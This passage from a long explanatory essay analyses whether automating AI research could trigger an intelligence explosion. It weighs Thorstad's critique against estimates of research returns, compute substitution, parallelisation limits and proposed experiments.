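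A growth spurt could still matter a great deal. Suppose r is 1.5 for the first five doublings and then drops to 0.7, without any sudden change in the pace of progress at that moment. The sixth doubling takes about two and a half months and the seventh more than three. The ninth takes six months, as the first did, but by the end of it only three years have passed and the algorithms are 512 times better. Showing that r would eventually fall below 1 would therefore rule out endless acceleration, but not a temporary spurt of this size.

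The model also holds compute fixed, so it could underestimate the chance of an explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two further feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it automates the factories that make them. These loops would be slower, since building a chip factory takes far longer than training a model, but they could produce accelerating progress even if software alone had an r below 1.

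### Would better algorithms bring power?

The equation has no term for money, weapons or factories. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at making AI training more efficient, from the broad capabilities needed for most valuable work. The loop could run on narrow capabilities alone. Ord gives one reason why these might improve faster than broad ones: much recent progress has depended on training AI with problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. There are many such problems in AI research, such as making a program run faster, but far fewer in winning a negotiation or governing a country.

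Chan and colleagues add that even AI systems far better than humans at almost everything might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory compliance would still take time.

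## Are the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion justified?

The standard model shows what conditions would make AI progress explode, but not whether those conditions hold. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the hypothesis have never given good evidence for the growth they predict. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes how fast and how far they would improve after that.

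His wording has become milder. In 2022 he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in an abstract on the Global Priorities Institute's website and "implausible" in the working paper. In the published paper he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend because an assumption can lack support and still be true. But he also writes in that paper that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and a lack of support for its assumptions is not enough to establish that.

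### The hypothesis Thorstad attacks

Thorstad divides the singularity hypothesis into a quantity, a rate of growth and an end point. The quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. It is supposed to grow at an accelerating rate until there is a break in human history, after which people's future depends on machines far more intelligent than they are. Two advocates, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, imagine a machine at least 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), imagines one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

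Even exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent annual growth, or about 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for part of that time it may have grown faster than exponentially. A 1960 model extended the curve and predicted that population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 model described past growth well but wrongly assumed that the pattern would continue.

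### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved medicines in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet the growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad accepts that AI systems would handle the volume of existing knowledge better than people, but argues that the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find.

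His most relevant example is the computer chip. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

The same figures can support the other side. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only about four times to keep the pace steady. The ratio between these two numbers, called r in the standard model, is about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas did become harder to find, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated sharply if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the supply of chip researchers.

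This shows that falling research productivity is compatible with accelerating progress, but not that an explosion is coming. AI systems cannot improve chips by thinking alone, since new generations of chips need new factories, and software may have much weaker returns. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth include falling productivity, but argues that even a small decline becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. In those models, however, the workforce also grows with every round.

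*When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds that progress in one field can help another. Chip designers and software developers, for example, benefit from each other's advances. In the paper's model, automating research strengthens these links and offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and both effects make explosive growth more likely.

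### Bottlenecks and physical limits

One slow part can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work in a program became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the program would run only ten times faster. Thorstad expects self-improvement to have many slow parts, because mines, chip factories and power supplies take time to build. Some algorithms may also be close to the best possible performance.

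He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His example supports only the weaker conclusion that there is a ceiling on speed. A tenfold ceiling would rule out the hypothesis as he defines it, but not the constant tenfold speed-up that Ord warns about.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a newer version of this objection, based on the time that experiments take. In his model, a researcher chooses an idea to test from a pool in which a share p would work. Intelligence, written β (beta), is the probability of picking the best idea available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, so the chance of choosing an idea that works is

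β + (1 − β) × p

If one idea in ten works, a perfect chooser (β = 1) always succeeds and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the perfect chooser is about five times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches ten, the ratio between the two values of β, but never exceeds it.

A test takes the same amount of time no matter who chooses it. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were physical and slow, and 9.4 units in a digital setting where each test was 100 times faster. This supports Carlsmith's point that some science depends on slow trials. But Luuk sets the limit himself when he picks the values of β, and he leaves out other uses of intelligence, such as designing a quicker test or learning more from a failed one. He also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital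 work, which includes much of AI research.

Physical limits are harder to dispute. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more of them together produces dangerous heat. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept this, because growth could go very far before reaching a physical limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought on far less power than a data centre uses. Developers can also get more compute by buying more chips of the same kind, if they have the money and electricity.

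### Hardware and intelligence

The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five fields, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, making it grow exponentially would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

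The difficulty with this argument is that chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a straight line can represent exponential improvement, as Ord points out. Thorstad expects people to object to his measures, and invites them to supply one that shows steady exponential growth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since published such a measure. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon of leading systems had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered some recent values by up to a fifth.

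METR's result shows exponential growth and chess ratings show linear growth, but each describes performance on one kind of task, so neither proves how intelligence grows. Thorstad is right that anyone who claims a thousandfold increase in intelligence must explain what has increased and why it would bring more power or better AI designs. But his claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware also requires a scale for measuring intelligence.

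### Chalmers on proportional gains

Chalmers's argument for an explosion depends on what Thorstad calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always produces at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound, and after 50 generations the latest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the original designer.

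The result changes if the gains shrink. Suppose the first generation adds 10 per cent, the second 9 per cent and the third 8.1 per cent, with each gain nine-tenths of the last. Then intelligence never reaches three times its starting level. Chalmers therefore needs proportionality to hold over many generations.

Chalmers offers Alan Turing as evidence. He suggests that the difference between Turing and an average person was relatively small but led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing helped to create the computer and the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high later.

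He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" doesn't fix the argument, because Turing's early machines could not design anything. His achievement may also show that his design ability was far above average, in which case a large difference in ability produced a large result. These are good objections to the example, but they don't settle whether the thesis is true. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much further progress each improvement in AI makes possible.

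### Bostrom on falling recalcitrance

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low. The first human-level AI might be a simulation of a human brain, which its makers could quickly simplify. Developers could also give a system more to read or more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be all that is missing, or that a system might suddenly become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad regards both ideas as restatements of the hypothesis, since Bostrom offers no evidence that either is likely.

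Bostrom's case for faster-than-exponential growth depends on the historical assumption that AI systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while human effort stayed roughly constant. If equal effort produces ever larger gains, each unit of improvement must be getting easier, so recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Once the system supplies the effort itself, effort is proportional to I. The rate of improvement is effort divided by recalcitrance, so it is proportional to I², which gives hyperbolic growth.

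Thorstad rejects both halves of the assumption. Effort was not constant, because doubling the number of transistors came to require 18 times as much research as it once had, and doubling the transistors did not double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The correction about effort is not enough to support that conclusion. Bostrom's equation concerns the effort behind each additional unit of improvement, not each doubling. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it added around 3 million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. The table shows the equation's results under different readings of the record, assuming that effort becomes proportional to I once AI does the research.

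| Reading of the record | Recalcitrance | Growth after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence doubled with transistors, and effort was constant | Falls as 1/I | Faster than exponential |
| Intelligence doubled with transistors, and effort rose 18-fold | Falls as about 1/I^0.8 | Still faster than exponential |
| Intelligence rose by equal steps, and effort rose 18-fold | Rises | Eventually slows down |

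Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. Even the last row assumes that a system's research output is proportional to its score. If a few more points on a test enabled a system to do a researcher's job, its output might rise enormously.

### Is the claim extraordinary?

Thorstad's other objection concerns the burden of proof. He thinks long-lasting growth at these rates is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low probability before anyone considers the evidence for it. If so, it would take more than physical possibility and a few suggestive considerations to make the claim credible.

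Some defenders think the starting probability is higher, because the world economy seems to have grown faster than exponentially over the long run, a pattern the economist David Roodman modelled in 2020. If growth has accelerated for most of history, another acceleration would be less surprising. Sceptics answer that history may instead contain a few jumps to faster growth, with a fairly constant growth rate between them, and that economic growth in any case differs from growth in machine intelligence.

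The population forecast failed for a reason that might not apply to AI, so its failure is compatible with the defenders' account. For much of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children and population growth slowed. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more computers and run more AI workers on them. Thorstad's starting probability therefore looks too low, but we cannot infer from economic history how hard it is to improve an AI system, or that the result would be a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person.

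### More researchers instead of cleverer ones

Several of Thorstad's critics think the argument should be about research labour instead of intelligence, much like the "labour explosion" Ord describes. After such an explosion, a company might have far more research labour than all its human competitors combined, which would be a remarkable change whether or not anyone called it a rise in intelligence.

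Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, also shift the argument by distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is nearly as worrying for AI safety but has much better arguments for it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an unsigned abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, a research group in Hong Kong, similarly accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but defends the idea that self-improvement could soon change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

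This defence gives up the claim that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, which most of Thorstad's objections concern. Someone who expects only a large, temporary acceleration can accept nearly all of those objections, but still needs evidence that automated researchers would together form a productive workforce.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Rebooting the singularity* challenged the assumption that doubling compute would double the number of useful AI researchers. The reader argued that giving a chatbot twice as much time to think doesn't make its answers twice as good, and that two new hires bring different ideas and training, whereas two copies of an AI start out identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of an imaginary researcher called Ava, whose copies could work on different problems at the same time, learn different things and develop their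 own ideas. A company that hired human researchers instead would have to settle for weaker candidates as it ran out of people as good as Ava.

The reader agreed that a few copies would help, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots. In the standard model, this dispute is about λ, which falls when researchers duplicate each other's work. Halving λ also halves r, so if r were 1.5 for a varied human workforce, it would be 0.75 for copies with half the λ, and progress would slow. We can't settle this from past human research, because no one has ever employed thousands of identical researchers.

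Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also use estimates of r from the history of software. They gave the lower end of one 90 per cent interval as 0.082, but Kirk-Giannini accepted the same reader's correction to 0.82. The corrected interval, 0.82 to 2.42, includes values on both sides of 1, so both strong growth and a slowdown are plausible on this evidence. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, adds that the threshold of 1 applies only if progress comes from intellectual work alone.

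### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues from the record since Good's prediction and counts "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. According to El Louadi, experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers originated every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He thinks talk of superintelligence distracts people from lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. But concentrated power could itself lead to permanent disempowerment, so one of the harms he lists overlaps with the danger he dismisses.

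Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is good evidence against I. J. Good's timetable, but much weaker evidence against his mechanism. The feedback loop would start only when machines could do the work of an AI researcher, and for nearly all of that time none could.

El Louadi supports his case with two graphs. One shows AI performance improving smoothly from 2012 to 2025, without the sudden bend he would expect from self-improvement. But he calculated this performance from the growth in training compute instead of measuring it, using a known formula in which performance improves smoothly with compute. The line would therefore have been smooth even if better algorithms had sped up real progress.

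In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, which contradicts the claim that the trend did not bend. But an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress on this index moved to a faster pace and then stayed there, whereas an explosion would require the pace to keep rising.

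El Louadi's other graph compares annual spending on research and development with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. However, scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the best models were already near 90, so the gains had to shrink.

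Newer tests have left more room for improvement. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions. This fast rise on one test is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown, but it doesn't show that AI caused its own improvement.

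El Louadi's claim that humans direct the process has held up better, but it is becoming less complete. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

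## Could limits on computing power, experiments and automation stop the feedback loop?

The returns to research effort, r, determine whether progress would keep speeding up once AI did all the research. Nobody can observe this yet, so researchers estimate r from the work of human programmers. As with computer chips, they divide the number of times performance has doubled, measured here as software efficiency, by the number of times research effort has doubled. The estimate is a good guide to the future only if both measurements are accurate and automated research would meet no obstacle that human research has not yet met.

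### What the estimates of r measure

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, focuses mainly on programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train such a program to a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of program ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

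Eth and Davidson then raised these figures by judgement, because the estimates leave out gains that developers make after the main training run and new abilities that do not show up as a reduction in the computing power needed. They thought that including either one might as much as double r, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4. But computers became far more plentiful during the years they studied, which may have helped researchers find better software, so they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Both adjustments are guesses, and the downward one alone could move r from one side of the threshold to the other.

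Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced new estimates for Epoch AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the central values of these estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. The value for language models was 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for image recognition (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1.

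Ho and Whitfill stress that their data are poor. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, but ideas move between fields. Language models rely on a component called a residual connection, which owes a lot to work on image recognition, so a count of language researchers misses some of the effort behind these models. Adding every image researcher would include many people whose work had nothing to do with language. They also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

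Ho and Whitfill's average estimate of λ, which describes how progress changes when more people work at the same time, was 1.40. This is hard to believe, because doubling the number of researchers would then make progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the two numbers used to calculate it.

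Even for language models, experts disagree about how fast efficiency has improved. The table converts estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues into values of r, assuming that research effort grew 2.36-fold a year, the rate at which Tadepalli thinks staff at leading companies has grown since late 2022. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text.

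| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.5 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 1.1 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining in general | 1.3 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.7 |

The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and staff numbers leave out the growth in compute. Still, it shows that a disagreement about one measurement can change the prediction from a slowdown to an explosion.

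Tadepalli estimates that the returns to reducing the compute needed to run a model, which determines how many automated researchers a company can have, are 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His estimate for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He calculates the capability figure by combining the growth in METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. On his assumptions, each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. But METR chose those tasks for testing AI, and real research may contain a larger share of very long projects.

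Tadepalli then drew values at random from the plausible range for each input. Both returns were above 1, as an explosion requires, in 49 per cent of 200,000 draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, much of which is weak. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws.

### Can more thinking replace more computers?

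These estimates of r don't show what would happen if research labour grew enormously while the compute for experiments stayed the same. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. A team with few computers can choose its experiments more carefully and catch mistakes before they waste a run. If this works well, σ is above 1. If an idea is worth little until somebody tests it on a large model, σ is below 1, and a shortage of compute holds back even a brilliant team.

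The table shows how much total research effort increases when labour grows and compute does not. It uses the formula in Whitfill and Wu, with labour and compute weighted equally.

| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 250,000-fold |

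At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour could never do more than double research effort. Any value below 1 produces a ceiling of this kind, though its height varies. In the standard model, the growth rate of A, the quality of the algorithms, is proportional to

A^(φ − 1) × (research effort)^λ

Once research effort reaches its ceiling, the growth rate can keep rising only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that unlikely, so they think a σ below 1 would make a software-only explosion implausible.

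If σ is above 1, the compute limit disappears from the condition, and r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, a lack of compute weakens the loop without capping it. Writing γ (gamma) for the weight of compute in research effort, the condition is then

r > 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that γ is about two-thirds. The threshold for r would therefore be 3, well above all their central estimates.

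To measure σ, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest one can replace the other. On this measure σ was 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the price of labour relative to compute went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in compute per employee.

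Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting experiments close in size to a company's largest training run instead of raw compute. If a company acquires 100 times as much research compute but its largest training run also becomes 100 times bigger, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

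Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments in advance, which is a serious problem for an analysis meant to show how companies vary that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two figures may define research differently, but outsiders evidently know little about how much compute goes to research, which is the quantity that matters most here.

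The analysis of raw compute has better data, but it fails a simple check. If it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

A company with limited compute could also learn more from small experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If automated researchers kept getting better at this, they could run a growing number of useful experiments on the same computers. But Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers who tested it only on small models might have underestimated one of the most important advances in the field.

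### How Chan and colleagues weigh the obstacles

Chan and colleagues include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but do not claim it will happen. They regard the estimates of r as reason to think that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would not prevent one. They call the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs.

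A shortage of **data** would affect some fields much more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Developers can instead train a model on its own successful attempts at problems that a computer can check, and AI research has many such problems. In biology, feedback from the real world is often slower, noisier and more expensive. A lack of data might therefore limit what the resulting systems can do outside computing without stopping the feedback loop.

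Chan and colleagues have only theoretical evidence about **tasks that AI cannot yet do**, and they admit that nobody knows which tasks these will be. Tadepalli's model shows why such tasks might not stop the feedback loop. If AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. If AI labour is also unlimited and no task can substitute for another, research effort could rise to ten times what people would achieve alone. When AI can do 99 per cent of tasks, the limit becomes 100 times. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another, which raises these limits to about 370 and 130,000 times. People would remain a bottleneck at every stage, but progress could still accelerate if the share of tasks that needed them shrank quickly enough.

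**Long training runs** are the obstacle with the least direct evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could keep improving an existing model instead of waiting months for each new one. It could also shorten the runs by making training more efficient. In an example from Forethought, developers who made training 30 times more efficient could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new system. But they would give up some capability for speed, and nobody knows how long they could keep doing this.

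### A tenfold faster pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation.

The supplementary material sets out the calculation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β, which stands for 1 − φ, is 1.01. This gives an r of about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, which is about 1.31. The next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, based on how quickly software improvements now reduce the compute needed for training. The total is

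4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Nine doublings make the algorithms 512 times better. The calculation assumes that r stays constant, leaves out limits on compute and data, and treats gains in training efficiency as if they were extra researchers.

The implausibly high value of λ also makes the acceleration faster. If λ were 1 and β were lower, so that r stayed at 1.39, the same method would give about 23 months. If r were 0.73, the lower end of Ho and Whitfill's interval for image recognition, the pace would never reach ten times today's through this loop.

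Another simplification probably makes the projection too slow. The calculation starts with today's pace, but a company that automated its research could suddenly have a much larger workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the workforce would be 2 million, compared with the thousands of people whom leading companies employ. If the AI systems worked as well as top researchers and had enough compute for experiments, progress might jump before the feedback loop had any effect.

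The projection is thus a useful estimate of how fast the loop could run under favourable conditions, but it is not evidence that those conditions will hold. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. On their rough figures, that would require a one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index to increase research productivity by 15 per cent, but recent gains have been closer to 9 per cent.

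### What changes if AI also improves hardware

Limited compute is a much less severe constraint if the supply of compute can grow. Davidson and colleagues' growth model combines the links between fields of research with an economic loop, in which a richer economy can pay for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

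Two fields that speed each other up can keep accelerating even if neither could do so alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software makes software progress 0.8 per cent faster and hardware progress 0.3 per cent faster, while a 1 per cent improvement in hardware makes hardware progress 0.8 per cent faster and software progress 0.3 per cent faster. If only software improves, its growth rate falls, because each 1 per cent improvement speeds up progress by only 0.8 per cent. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each becomes 1.1 per cent faster, and both growth rates rise.

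Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI, with software research fully automated but only 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors automated. It reached a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, but how fast it will advance remains an open question.

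This kind of growth could overcome a σ below 1, since companies would have more compute for experiments as well as more researchers. It would be slower than a software explosion, but it could begin before AI had much effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single AI company can spend its growing revenue on more chips, and that companies already do so.

### Could millions of AI researchers work together?

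Another weakness of the standard model is that it allows progress at any speed, provided there are enough researchers. Diminishing returns, as λ represents them, reduce the benefit of each additional researcher but never limit the total benefit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably in several rounds.

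Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, tools that let people or AI systems divide up work and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let many engineers test changes at once. If such tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being developed, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

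In Trammell's model, a software-only explosion would still require an r above 1, but that would no longer be enough. He nevertheless expects automated research to produce a technological explosion of some kind. AI systems could share code and records of experiments without years of training, so they might be much easier to coordinate than people. That would be a large advantage, but even a million researchers would have to wait for one computation to finish before starting another that depended on its result.

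Nathan Lambert has similar doubts, based on his experience training language models. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI now helps to improve AI, but he expects enough friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert's main objection is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Automated systems are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do many things well. He thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging other abilities. As a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, he saw great excitement about software that would design AI models automatically, but the software never changed his job.

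He also doubts that researchers can use huge numbers of AI agents. Someone who directs three or four gets a lot more done, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. And people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, based on company politics as well as science.

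These are good reasons to expect many agents to produce much less useful research than their number would suggest, at least while people choose the tasks. They are less convincing if the system can choose tasks itself. Lambert predicts that AI will soon meet the same limit, but he offers no measurements showing that it could not learn to plan hundreds of projects. The political friction would also last only as long as companies wanted people to control the compute, and a company that feared losing to a rival might let AI make more of those decisions.

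Lambert disagrees with Chan and colleagues mainly about whether AI can supply the judgement of the very best researchers, including the ability to find a new approach when the current one stops working. He does not deny that AI could soon replace most remote workers.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think that analysing more historical data would add little, and propose experiments instead. To test how far labour can replace compute, an experimenter could give similar researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare the improvements they find. If those with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, σ would probably be high. Because the compute is assigned at random, the result could not be due to differences in companies' strategies, as the patterns in Whitfill and Wu's data might be.

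To check whether improvements discovered on small models still work on large ones, researchers could also try the same set of changes at several sizes and see how often the changes that did best on small models also did best on large ones. They could measure how much recent progress came from better training data, for instance by training an old design on new data and a new design on old data. If data accounted for most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely, though AI might learn to produce better data too.

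Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for the same length of time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The experimenters could then provide better coordination tools and see how much that size changed. This would help separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the difficulty of finding new ideas, which historical estimates of r tend to mix.

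Better measurements of efficiency progress would be particularly useful. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest progress did.

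AI companies already have some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of recent models and to show how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the last of these. It is harder for outsiders to test whether small experiments predict large ones, because the final stage of the test requires a training run as big as those behind the leading models.

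## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and when might it do so alone?

AI companies have begun to publish some of the measurements that researchers ask for, and in autumn 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The results concern three things that people often confuse: the share of research work that AI does, how much that work speeds up progress, and whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

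If AI instantly did the programming that takes up half the time in every research project, projects would finish only twice as fast. Progress would then continue at that faster pace, and would accelerate only if each gain from AI led to a larger one.

### How much of the work AI does

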